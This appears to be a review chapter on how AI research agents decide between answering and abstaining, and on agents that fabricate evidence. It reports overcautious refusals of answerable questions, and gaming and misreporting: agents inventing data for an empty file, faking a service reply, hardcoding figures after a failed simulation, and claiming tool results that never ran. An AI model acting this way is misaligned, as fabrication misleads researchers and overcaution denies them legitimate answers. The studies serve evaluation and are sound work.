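| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 1.4% |

In many of their wrong answers, the open models mentioned the warning but gave the number anyway. Allowing models to answer "cannot be determined" greatly reduced the rate of wrong answers after a warning, to 18.2%, but rates for individual models still ranged from 0% to 59%. A plain warning was enough for only one of the three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness should therefore withhold any result that a check proves wrong, instead of relying on the model to disregard it.

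Withholding the count prevents false answers, but the agent rarely gives the correct one. In the same test, the open models' share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4% when the count was withheld, because the agent reported in nearly every run that the count could not be determined.

On the real APIs, a much simpler check did better. The harness rejected any request with a filter name that wasn't on the API's published list. With the faulty documentation, this raised the share of correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the agent got an immediate error instead of a silent failure and could usually find the right name. The check can't detect a misspelled value, or a wrong filter inside a longer search string like those UniProt uses.

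## Declining to answer when the retrieved context is incomplete

Withholding a bad result keeps it out of the answer but leaves the agent with incomplete information. For the cuprous oxide question, the agent might have an empty database field, a few passages on related oxides and the abstract of a paper on the compound. It can answer, search further or decline. Declining is sometimes right, but an agent that declines too readily will report that no information is available even when it has some or could easily find it.

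### Sufficient context

A retrieved context is sufficient for a question if it contains everything needed to support a definite answer. The answer doesn't have to appear word for word, and a context full of relevant text can still be insufficient. Here are some invented contexts for the question about the band gap of Cu2O:

| Retrieved context | Sufficient? |
|---|---|
| A passage that gives the measured gap of Cu2O | Yes |
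| A passage reporting that Cu2O starts to absorb light at a wavelength of 590 nanometres | Yes, for a rough value, because 1,240 divided by the wavelength gives the gap in eV (here 2.1) |
| A passage that gives the gap of CuO | No |
| A database record with an empty band-gap field | No |
| The first 20 of 300 matching records, none with a gap | No |
| Two records with different gaps and no word on how anyone obtained them | Not for a single value |

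The last case is common in materials science. *MatQuery* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a prototype for querying six public materials databases in plain language. Four of the databases list SiO2 with band gaps of 0, 4.61, 5.47 and 5.52 eV. Three of those records specify the crystal's symmetry, each a different one, so they probably describe different crystals. An agent with all four records still can't give a single band gap for SiO2. Zhang and Chen found 3,275 groups of records with the same composition and at least two band gaps, and in 31.6% of these groups the values differed by more than 0.5 eV.

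In *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models use supplied documents, a model should decline to answer when the evidence is missing, contradictory, or cut off partway by the software that splits documents into short passages. If the evidence is contradictory, the model may also point out the conflict. The test has 54 questions with missing evidence but only three with contradictory evidence and three with cut-off evidence, so its abstention score mostly reflects how models handle missing evidence.

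Context can be sufficient to answer a question and still be wrong. A passage with a misprinted band gap supports a definite answer as well as a correct passage does. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) treats insufficient context and incorrect context as separate problems. It cites Joren and colleagues (2025), who formalised sufficiency and found that strong models often made up an answer when the context was insufficient.

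### Why a model reports that nothing is available

The most direct cause is an instruction to use only the retrieved text, which many research assistants give the model. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for papers on particle detectors. Its prompt includes "Use only the supplied evidence passages" and a fixed reply, ABSTAIN, for insufficient evidence. A model that follows such a prompt must decline whenever the search misses the evidence it needs, even if it could have answered from memory.

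*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect of such an instruction on six open models, giving them one retrieved passage per question. When the prompt allowed only the passage as a source, the models declined 93% to 99% of the questions that couldn't be answered from the document collection, but also 33% to 78% of those that could. When the models could also use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable questions. Many of the extra refusals followed the instruction correctly, because the search had returned the passage the question was based on only 46% of the time.

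Irrelevant passages can have a similar effect. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, on factual questions that it could usually answer without help. They picked these questions by asking the model repeatedly without passages, so it is unsurprising that it declined none of them when tested without passages. It declined 35.5% when given ten irrelevant passages, but none when one of the ten was relevant. This shows that unhelpful text can keep a model from using what it knows.

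Chandradevan and colleagues found the opposite effect, but they compared irrelevant passages with a message that the search had found nothing, rather than with no search. A model given ten irrelevant passages seems to treat the task as finding the answer in the text. It sometimes declines to answer and sometimes answers with a near match.

Training can make models refuse more often. R-tuning finds questions that a model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. In Zhou and colleagues' test, this raised the share of refusals with ten irrelevant passages from 35.5% to 67.8%. Another method did better by including irrelevant passages in the training examples and training the model to give the correct answer if it already knew it and to refuse otherwise. This lowered the share of refusals to 27.0%, and correct outcomes (right answers plus justified refusals) rose from 29.0% to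 62.0% of all questions. However, when one of the ten passages was relevant, correct outcomes fell from 86.3% to 78.7%.

An agent may also stop after searching one source. Of the six databases in MatQuery, five have a field for the band gap, four for the formation energy and only one for the dielectric constant. An agent that searches one of them at random for a dielectric constant will find nothing five times out of six. The Crystallography Open Database, which collects measured crystal structures, has no band-gap field.

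Finally, the model can overlook an answer in the retrieved text. In one of Thakur and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked which animal in a video game scares off cave spiders. It replied that the context did not contain the answer, although the top passage stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos.

These refusals look much the same to a user but need different fixes. A developer can find the cause by rerunning a refused question with the right passage supplied by hand. If the model then answers, the problem was in the search; otherwise, it is in the prompt or the model.

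### Measuring abstention

Four measures describe how well an agent chooses between answering and declining:

- Coverage is the share of all questions that the agent answers.
- Selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that it answers correctly.
- The over-refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines.
- The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions that it declines.

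Take two invented agents and 100 questions, 80 of which are answerable:

| | Cautious agent | Eager agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct / wrong / declined | 44 / 4 / 32 | 64 / 12 / 4 |
| Unanswerable: answered / declined | 2 / 18 | 14 / 6 |
| Coverage | 50% | 90% |
| Selective accuracy | 88% | 71% |
| Over-refusal rate | 40% | 5% |
| Correct abstention rate | 90% | 30% |

No single measure is enough. An agent that declines every question has a correct abstention rate of 100%, and one that answers only the easiest question may have a selective accuracy of 100%. A test should therefore include both answerable and unanswerable questions and report at least one measure for each.

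Over-refusal rates are hard to compare because studies define "answerable" differently. Thakur and colleagues count a question as answerable if the document collection contains the answer, Zhou and colleagues if the model can usually answer it from memory, and Setiawan if the model gets it right when it has good passages. For an agent, the fairest definition also includes questions that it could have answered with another tool call. The rates in these three studies leave out such questions, so they probably understate how often a research agent gives up too soon.

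### When an answer is worth giving

Whether the cautious or the eager agent is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong answer −*k* and an abstention 0. If the agent's answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Answering is better than abstaining if this is greater than 0. Rearranging gives

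*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, *k* is 3 and the agent should answer only when *p* is above 0.75. With *k* = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with *k* = 9 it is 0.9. With *k* = 0, the agent should always answer. Tests that count an abstention as a wrong answer, like the ToolUniverse comparison, have *k* = 0 and so reward guessing.

Under this rule, the cautious agent in the table scores 44 − 6*k* and the eager one 64 − 26*k*. They tie at *k* = 1. At *k* = 3, the cautious agent scores 26 and the eager one −14.

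Abstaining also has a downside, because the researcher then has to find the answer some other way. If an abstention carries a penalty of *c*, the threshold for answering falls to (*k* − *c*) / (1 + *k*). With *k* = 3 and *c* = 1, it is 0.5 instead of 0.75.

An agent can also make another tool call. Suppose *k* is 3, abstaining scores 0, and the agent is 60% sure of its answer. Answering now has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, which is worse than abstaining. Suppose also that querying another database lowers the score by 0.1 and has a 50% chance of supplying a value that is 95% likely to be right. Answering with that value has an expected score of 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8, so the query has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3. The agent should therefore query the database and abstain only if the query doesn't supply a value.

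Estimating *p* is the difficult part. Zhou and colleagues asked a model each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. They evaluated these confidence estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. On English questions, the score was 0.127 with no passages, 0.026 with one relevant passage among ten, and 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones. The estimates were therefore least reliable when the search had failed, which is when reliable estimates matter most.

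### What retrieval does to abstention

DeclineCraft is the broadest test of these trade-offs so far, with 27 models. Its questions are about the game Minecraft, whose online encyclopedia keeps a dated history of every page. Thakur and colleagues limited the models' search tool to the pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 700 questions from those pages and 300 about items whose pages were created later, so the search could not find them. They also checked that the models were unlikely to have learned about the new items in training.

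Each model answered with no retrieval, with a single search that returned five passages, or with repeated retrieval, in which it could request up to two more rounds. Some models ran both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, for a total of 40 combinations. These are the averages:

| | No retrieval | Single retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
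| Correct abstention rate | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Answerable questions declined | 9.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search improved all three measures. It significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 combinations, probably because the model could detect when the passages did not cover the subject of the question. For a question about copper horse armour, for example, the passages covered leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper.

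Repeated retrieval significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 combinations and hardly improved accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the "Sulfur Cube", a creature added after the cut-off, and correctly declined to answer after one search. After more searching, it found a page on the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature and described the wrong one. A scientific agent could make the same mistake if it searched for Cu2O, found only CuO and treated the two as the same compound.

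Some of the drop seems to come from the extra text alone, and it is not clear how much comes from searching again. Among 11 of the models, correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated retrieval.

This result is weak evidence against trying a second source, because every search in DeclineCraft went to the same collection. That collection lacked the answers to the 300 unanswerable questions by design, so searching it again could only do harm on those questions. On the answerable questions, the first search had already found the right passage 91% of the time, which left little to gain. A research agent that searches a second materials database has a real chance of finding something new, but it should check that what it finds concerns the same compound.

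Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models abstained more reliably. With a single search, Gemma 4 31B declined to answer 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3-Next only 13.0%, although Qwen3-Next was slightly more accurate on the answerable ones. Most of the models were small or from earlier generations, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

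#### Abstaining and denying the premise

An agent that can't find an item may go further and claim that it doesn't exist. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the answer is 4). These were three of the replies:

| Reply | Kind |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer and listed only other kinds of armour | Abstention |
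| Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give 0 points | Premise denial |
| Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, gave 8 points | Made-up answer |

Only the first counts as correct. A premise denial is a definite claim based on the absence of evidence, though it may sound cautious. In science, the equivalent would be telling a researcher that a newly synthesised compound does not exist because a database from last year doesn't list it.

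Premise denials made up 32.4% of replies to the unanswerable questions without retrieval, 13.8% with a single search and 17.5% with repeated retrieval. Turning on thinking made them more common. Without retrieval, it changed 372 abstentions into premise denials and 51 premise denials into abstentions across 13 models, and it lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points. With a single search, its average effect on correct abstention was close to zero.

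If premise denials also count as abstentions, the results for retrieval hold but those for thinking change. The prompt did not mention that the game might contain items newer than the documents, and Thakur and colleagues did not test whether mentioning this would help.

#### Training that overshoots

Thakur and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Trust-Align 7B correctly declined 89.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 57.0% for the model it was built from. But its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 57.9% to 24.5%, because it attempted only 42.7% of them. When it did answer, it was right slightly less often than the original model (57.4% compared with 60.5%).

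Trust-Align's developers trained it to answer only from documents, whereas DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory, but this difference explains little of the drop. The search missed the right passage for only about 63 of the 700 answerable questions, and Trust-Align declined 401, so it had the right passage in its context for at least about 338 of the questions it declined. The original model scored 52.4% on the questions that Trust-Align declined.

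A prompt can do much of what training does. Abstain-R1 3B reached a correct abstention rate of 87.7% with its own prompt. The model it was built from reached 35.7% with the standard prompt and 75.7% with Abstain-R1's prompt, so the prompt accounted for about 40 of the 52 points. A developer can also change a prompt quickly and undo the change if the agent becomes too cautious.

#### Does a video game tell us about science?

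The exact rates from DeclineCraft probably don't transfer to scientific tools. Minecraft's designers chose the strength of copper horse armour, so nobody can work it out from other materials, whereas a band gap follows from physics and an agent can often estimate it with a predictor. Minecraft also has one encyclopedia that covers nearly everything in the game, while scientific data is spread over many databases that use different names and have different gaps. In DeclineCraft, an answer is missing only because it is too new, but a scientific search can also miss old, well-known facts.

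The effect of near matches is more likely to carry over to scientific tools, because scientific names are at least as easy to confuse as "Sulfur Cube" and "Magma Cube". The trade-off between caution and coverage should also hold, since Zhou and colleagues found it with ordinary factual questions.

### Tests on scientific material

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SciCUEval*, tested 18 models on ten sets of questions from biology, chemistry, physics, biomedicine and materials science. About 2,070 of the 11,343 questions asked for information that was missing from the supplied context. To make the absence hard to spot, the researchers filled the context with similar material, such as 200 to 300 related rows from a table. The second column shows how often a model found the right information when it was there:

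| Model | Found relevant information | Declined when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.0% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.7% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.1% | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score of all 18 models but rarely detected that information was missing. In DeclineCraft, too, models that answered well did not necessarily decline well. The 18 models are now old, so their rates are of limited use as a guide to current agents. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the models declined answerable questions, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead could partly reflect a general tendency to decline.

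Gao and colleagues' detector-literature system did far better on a much smaller test. It searched 378 documents and declined all 12 questions that the documents could not answer. Twelve questions are too few to show that it is reliable, because a system that wrongly answered one in five such questions would still decline all 12 about 7% of the time. The researchers also give no over-refusal rate, which matters because a system that always replied ABSTAIN would have had the same perfect score.

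They also tried expanding the search to passages on related detector concepts. This made the system more likely to answer questions it should have declined, because the search returned plausible passages about similar technologies.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests tool-using agents on 263 pairs of everyday tasks in simulated services. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but hold back on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or two conflicting records. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

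The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and held back on 59.1% of those they should not. They were best at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool (67% of pairs) and worst at noticing conflicting evidence (28%). Agents may therefore do badly on questions like the band gap of SiO2, where the databases disagree. When a problem emerged during the run and agents failed to hold back, the warning had already appeared in a tool result 74% of the time.

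In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took no harmful action but also didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. A researcher who gets such a reply can't tell whether the agent had good reason to abstain or the run failed.

### Asking the researcher

AgentAbstain also counts a request for clarification as abstaining. If the context is insufficient because the question is vague, asking is better than refusing, since the researcher may be able to say in one sentence which form of SiO2 they meant.

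Zhang and Chen tried this with MatQuery in a pilot of 50 sessions, in 30 of which the request left something out. Two AI reviewers judged whether each answer was valid, and team members with a background in materials science checked their labels. An answer counts as invalid here if either reviewer flagged it:

| Version | Queries that ran | Valid answers | Invalid answers | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
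| Direct, no questions | 42 | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| Direct, could ask | 38 | 21–29 | 17 | 18 |
| Adapted, no questions | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapted, asked | 16 | 14–15 | 1 | 77 |

(The ranges give the two reviewers' separate counts.)

The adapted version, which asked questions, gave 1 invalid answer, compared with 20 for the direct version, which asked none. However, the number of queries that ran also fell, from 42 to 16. Under the scoring rule above, the adapted version scores 14 − *k*, using the lower count of 14 valid answers, and the direct version scores 19 − 20*k*. The adapted version scores higher if *k* is more than about 0.26, so even a modest penalty for invalid answers makes it the better choice.

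Asking did not cause the whole difference, because the two versions also wrote their queries differently. Without questions, the adapted method produced only two queries that ran. It is fairer to compare versions that use the same method. With the direct method, the option to ask reduced invalid answers only from 20 to 17, though valid answers rose from 19 to between 21 and 29. Even this comparison is rough, because the scripted replies failed to answer ten of the agent's questions properly.

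The questions were also poorly chosen. Of the 77 that the adapted version asked, 65 were not about a missing detail that would have changed the result. Zhang and Chen suggest that a system run the query with each possible value of the missing detail and ask only if the results differ. They used such runs to label the omitted details in the pilot.

### May the agent answer from memory?

When retrieval falls short, the model may still have the answer from its training. Developers disagree about whether an agent should use it.

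The argument for answering only from retrieved text is that a researcher can check the answer against it. An answer from memory comes without a source, and the model may have combined details from several. Gao and colleagues make this argument for particle detectors, where a timing measurement means little without the radiation dose, voltage and temperature at which it was taken, and where an unsupported claim could end up in a detector's design. Memory is also weak on the details that people look up in databases. Without tools, Lee and colleagues' model was off by more than 1 eV on unfamiliar crystals. The models in DeclineCraft averaged 24.3% accuracy without retrieval, even though most of the material was old enough to be in their training data.

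The argument for letting agents answer from memory is that they otherwise miss good answers. When the prompt allowed models to use only the retrieved passage, they declined at least a third of the answerable questions in DeclineCraft. An agent shouldn't report that the boiling point of water is unknown just because a materials database doesn't list it.

Zhou and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both approaches. Their program compares how consistent a model's answers are with and without the retrieved passages. If the model seems to know the answer, the program lets it answer from memory. The program considers abstaining only if neither memory nor the passages seem reliable. They tested it by giving ten irrelevant passages to the model that had been trained with such passages. Replacing a simple confidence cut-off with this program reduced over-refusal from 46.2% to 17.6% and raised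 correct outcomes from 67.3% to 72.9%. The test used short factual questions, which models tend to answer well from memory.

A model can also use its memory to check the retrieved text. Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, gave the passage to three small models, and told them to abstain if the context was insufficient. The models answered at most 3% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when the passage was altered, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The models were following the instruction, since the altered passage contained enough information for an answer.

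Setiawan then had each model answer the question again without any passages, and abstain if it was confident of a different answer. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. In research this loss could be worse, because a new measurement that contradicts the textbook would cause the same conflict. When the two answers conflict, the agent should therefore look for another source or report the disagreement rather than discard the retrieved value.

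People disagree partly because they have different questions in mind. A strong model's memory will often meet the threshold of 0.75 for a well-known constant, but rarely for the band gap of a compound that appears in only two papers. A blanket ban on answering from memory may also be getting harder to enforce, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often answered that way in Chandradevan and colleagues' test.

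The best policy for a research agent is probably to let it answer from memory but clearly mark what comes from memory and what comes from retrieved evidence. For cuprous oxide, the agent could reply: "The database has no band gap for Cu2O. The measured value is about 2.1 eV, but that is from general knowledge and I have no source for it. I have not searched the literature." The researcher gets a usable number, can see how far to trust it, and learns where to look next.

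## Answering without enough evidence after a lookup or tool fails

Instead of declining too readily, an agent that lacks evidence may answer anyway. With the band gap of cuprous oxide, this could take several forms:

- Overcommitment: the evidence doesn't settle the question, but the agent gives a definite answer. For example, it finds two conflicting band gaps for Cu2O and reports one of them as the value.
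- Undisclosed substitution: the agent can't get the data, uses something else and doesn't mention it. For example, the database is down, so the agent reports a number from memory as the database's value.
- Invented tool result: the agent reports a result from a tool that never ran or returned nothing. For example, it writes that the predictor gives 1.9 eV, although it never called the predictor.

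In each case the answer looks normal. A researcher can catch overcommitment by reading the evidence the agent cites, but finding a hidden substitute or an invented result usually requires checking the agent's code or tool-call log.

### Definite answers to contested claims

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MOF-VERIFY*, measured overcommitment on questions about metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. Chemists study these materials for uses such as capturing carbon dioxide. The test has 1,270 questions in four groups:

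- Structure: does a particular record in a crystal database belong to the named MOF? In about half of the questions, the record is real but belongs to another material or is otherwise a decoy.
- Synthesis: did a particular paper report this recipe? In about half of the questions, the researchers changed one detail, such as the temperature.
- Contested claims: does the literature support a general statement about MOFs?
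- Computation: should a chemist accept the result of a particular simulation?

In the first three groups, the correct answer is Yes, No or Uncertain. One contested claim is that a MOF has lost its atomic-scale order if its sharp X-ray diffraction peaks disappear on heating. The correct answer is Uncertain, because the peaks disappear both when a MOF decomposes and when it turns into a glass, and the question doesn't specify which happened.

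Ten models answered these questions under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, they had only their memory. With retrieval, they received up to eight excerpts from a collection of 1,252 documents. With supplied evidence, they received the source documents or database records for each question, so the search could not fail.

The score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall. For the verdict Uncertain, precision *P* is the share of the model's Uncertain answers that are right, and recall *R* is the share of truly uncertain questions that the model recognises. The F1 score for that verdict is

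F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, here on a scale from 0 to 100, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. These are the averages over the ten models. The last column is for the researchers' own harness, described below:

| Group | Questions | Closed-book | Retrieval | Supplied evidence | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 276 | 14.2 | 62.0 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
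| Synthesis | 869 | 22.6 | 52.8 | 61.3 | 51.6 |
| Contested claims | 117 | 56.3 | 49.2 | 61.0 | 58.6 |
| Computation | 8 | 5.7 | not tested | not tested | 57.0 |

Eighteen of the contested claims are truly uncertain. Across all models and conditions, the models answered Yes or No to 81.18% of them, although every prompt told them to abstain or answer Uncertain if they could not decide. They correctly abstained about 19% of the time, far below the 56% in DeclineCraft after a single search. Passages that don't mention a subject are probably easier to recognize as insufficient than passages that discuss it without settling the question.

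The overcommitment rate was highest when models were supplied with evidence, at 93.5%, compared with 77.2% closed-book and 72.8% with retrieval. With supplied evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.7-Max gave a definite verdict on every uncertain claim. A full set of papers seems to make models more likely to give a definite verdict, perhaps because each paper argues for a conclusion and the model has to detect on its own that the papers disagree or leave out a condition.

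Retrieval even lowered the overall score on contested claims for nine of the ten models, by 3 to 16 points. The exception was GPT-4o, which seldom gave a definite answer without retrieval and gained 26 points with it. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to retrieved evidence that conflicts or applies only under certain conditions. Retrieval also had less to add on contested claims than on the other groups. GPT-5.4 got 81 of the 117 contested claims right from memory in at least two of three attempts.

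The size of the drop is unclear because the reported figures for retrieval contradict each other. GPT-4o reportedly gave a definite verdict on 15 of the 18 uncertain claims, so it recognised at most three as uncertain. That would limit its F1 for Uncertain to 29, but the reported F1 is 55. The figures for six of the ten models conflict in this way. The two sets of figures probably cover different selections of claims. If the claims selected for retrieval were harder, that would explain part of the drop.

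### A harness that can return "Re-run"

The same researchers built a harness, also called MOF-VERIFY, in which the model doesn't decide the final verdict. For structure questions, the harness uses no language model. It looks up the material's name in a prepared table, fetches the matching crystal structure and compares it with the claim.

For recipes and contested claims, a model reads the paper and proposes a verdict, which it must support with an exact quotation if the verdict is Yes or No. A program with fixed rules then accepts the verdict only if it recognises the source, the record of where the evidence came from is complete, and no trusted sources contradict each other. Otherwise, the harness returns Uncertain or abstains.

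For computation questions, the harness runs SevenNet, a machine-learning model of the forces between atoms. The program moves the atoms step by step until the forces on them nearly vanish. If this happens within the permitted number of steps, the calculation has converged. The harness turns the outcome into a verdict:

```
calculation converged                  → Yes
calculation did not converge           → Re-run
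quantity is beyond what it can compute → Human-review
```

In one question, the program had only one step to relax a MOF called UiO-66, which needs tens of steps. It still produced an energy, which an agent could easily have reported, but the harness returned "Re-run" instead. In another question, the force limit was extremely strict. MOF-5, a simpler crystal, met it after 70 steps, but UiO-66 did not meet it within 80. An agent could not have known from the settings alone which result to trust, so it needs the program's record of whether the calculation converged.

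Across the first three groups, the harness averaged 62.8, compared with 54.7 for retrieval and 67.3 for supplied evidence. Its gain over retrieval came from structures and contested claims. On recipes, the harness scored slightly below retrieval, even though it had a prepared database of synthesis conditions that retrieval lacked.

On contested claims, the gain over the closed-book condition, where models had no evidence, was only 2.3 points. Lee and colleagues emphasise the 9.4-point gain over retrieval, but retrieval did worse than closed-book in this group. Some models also became more cautious and did worse on Yes and No verdicts. With GPT-5.4, F1 for Uncertain rose from 17 to 38, while F1 for Yes fell from 77 to 62 and for No from 81 to 63. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on all three verdicts.

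The computation result is the weakest evidence because it comes from eight questions. The compared models had no calculator, and the correct verdicts came from the same kind of calculations that the harness runs. Each model's overcommitment rate is based on only 18 uncertain claims, so one claim changes it by 5.6 points. The researchers report no such rate for the harness.

They also did not test the components separately. The prompt for reading papers includes a sentence stating that a wrong Yes or No is worse than abstaining, and this sentence alone may have produced much of the extra caution. Still, Re-run and Human-review are worth copying because the harness can return them when a calculation fails, and the researcher then knows what to do next.

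### Made-up data in place of a missing file

Overcommitment starts from real evidence, but when a file is missing, an agent may make up the evidence too. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested agents running on seven models. Each of its 33 research tasks contained a trap, such as empty data or a required service that was unavailable. The agent could call a command to quit and explain why the task was impossible.

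Human annotators found misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%). Adding runs with seriously flawed methods but no misconduct raises the share to 34.2%. The highest rates were for tasks that required a particular tool or method the agent could not use (95.2%) and for tasks with missing data (80.9%).

In one missing-data task, a file of sensor readings contained column names but no rows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave vibration levels and bearing temperatures for machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. In another task, the agent needed to call an AI service but had no access key. Qwen3.5 wrote a fake reply from the service, with a message number and usage statistics, and analysed it.

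The standard prompt was partly to blame because it forbade agents to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Yang and colleagues ran the three missing-data tasks three times with each model, with and without those instructions:

| Prompt | Completed the task with made-up data | Did so without disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids stopping | 36 of 63 runs | 13 of 63 runs |
| No such instruction | 35 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

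Removing the pressure not to give up hardly changed how often agents made up data, but made them much more likely to admit it. The 34.2% above therefore applies to agents told not to give up, and a developer can avoid part of the problem by allowing the agent to stop.

The paper's text reports that every model made up data in all the missing-data tasks, but the table gives 57% of runs even with the stricter prompt. The researchers did the annotation themselves and did not measure how well they agreed with each other.

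Disclosing a limitation only partly solves the problem. Agents often mentioned the limitation in a separate section but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged. For example, a maintenance schedule for machines that don't exist is still useless if the agent notes the limitation elsewhere in the report.

#### A protein analysis without the measurements

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test with 98 tasks from real research, includes a clear example of such a substitution. An agent had to compare the proteins, including those from microbes, in samples from different clinical groups. A mass spectrometer measures fragments of these proteins and records spectra, which software uses to identify the proteins and estimate how much of each is present.

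1. The agent looked for the raw spectra and found that they were unavailable.
2. It still had a file of protein sequences and tables describing what the proteins do.
3. From these, it constructed a simulated quantitative analysis instead of stopping.

The sequence file lists proteins that could be in a sample, but not how much of each protein any patient had. A difference between clinical groups in the simulated data could therefore come only from the agent's assumptions or from chance, and no later statistical test could fix this.

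The agent could have done part of the task honestly. The task also required removing protein fragments that might come from either humans or microbes, and the sequences alone are enough to find many of these. The agent could have delivered a list of those fragments and asked for the spectra.

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the agent labelled its numbers as simulated. They present the case only as an example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In another case, an agent lacked the standard programs for extracting images of single particles from electron microscope pictures and could not install them. It moved toward a lightweight substitute, and the researchers warn that the resulting coordinate files could pass for a completed analysis even though the agent had skipped essential steps. They also state that the test environment contained every library the tasks needed, which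 seems to conflict with the missing programs in this case.

#### When a simulation won't run

A tool may also be available but fail to produce a result. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to reproduce the computed results of 30 physics papers by writing the programs themselves. The best agent scored 34%, and none fully reproduced any paper.

In several tasks, the agents made up data in much the same way. The agent wrote a plausible simulation, which crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. It then filled the output files with fixed numbers or values from a simplified formula or hand-fitted curve, instead of diagnosing the problem. The files had the required format, so the switch would be hard to spot from the files alone.

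One task used a method for simulating quantum systems of many particles. The agent wrote most of the simulation, but a key stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced the figures drew exponential curves with constants typed into the code instead of using the simulation. The values in several important figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

The task instructions forbade this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of early instructions over a long run. If so, repeating the ban may help less than checking the work. One simple check is to change an input that should affect the result, such as the strength of an interaction, and rerun everything. If the figures don't change, they probably didn't come from the simulation.

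The best agent tested by Qiu and colleagues scored 92% for delivering the required files but 21% for the accuracy of the data in them, so complete output can be very misleading. They do not report how often agents made up data.

### Results from tools that never ran

An agent can invent a tool's result even when the tool works. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool result although no tool had returned anything. GPT-4o never did this, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did it in 38.5% of runs. The true rates are probably higher, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

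Most of these inventions depended on the design of the harness. The models wrote their tool calls as plain text, and the harness let them keep writing after a call. A model could therefore write a call to the weather tool and, in the same reply, a final answer containing a temperature. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without making the call. Among the commercial models, 462 of the 469 runs without a tool call ended this way.

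A different interface can change this behaviour. The open model Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness, but in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. Developers should check that the harness rejects any reply containing both a call and a final answer before they blame the model for invented results.

The simulated tools don't seem to be why the models invented results. In a smaller test with four OpenAI models, the share of invented results was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

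An agent can also report a real tool result for the wrong input. After the agent wrote its first call, Gurram changed one argument, for example replacing London with Manchester. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The change turned 286 runs from right to wrong, and in 157 of them the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

#### Why simple checks miss invented results

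Many tests would not catch an invented result. A common method checks whether the agent's reply contains words from a reference answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under it. The references in this test only described the task, so an invented forecast for Mumbai could pass by mentioning Mumbai. When Gurram checked the calls and values instead, the model was right in 5.6% of tasks.

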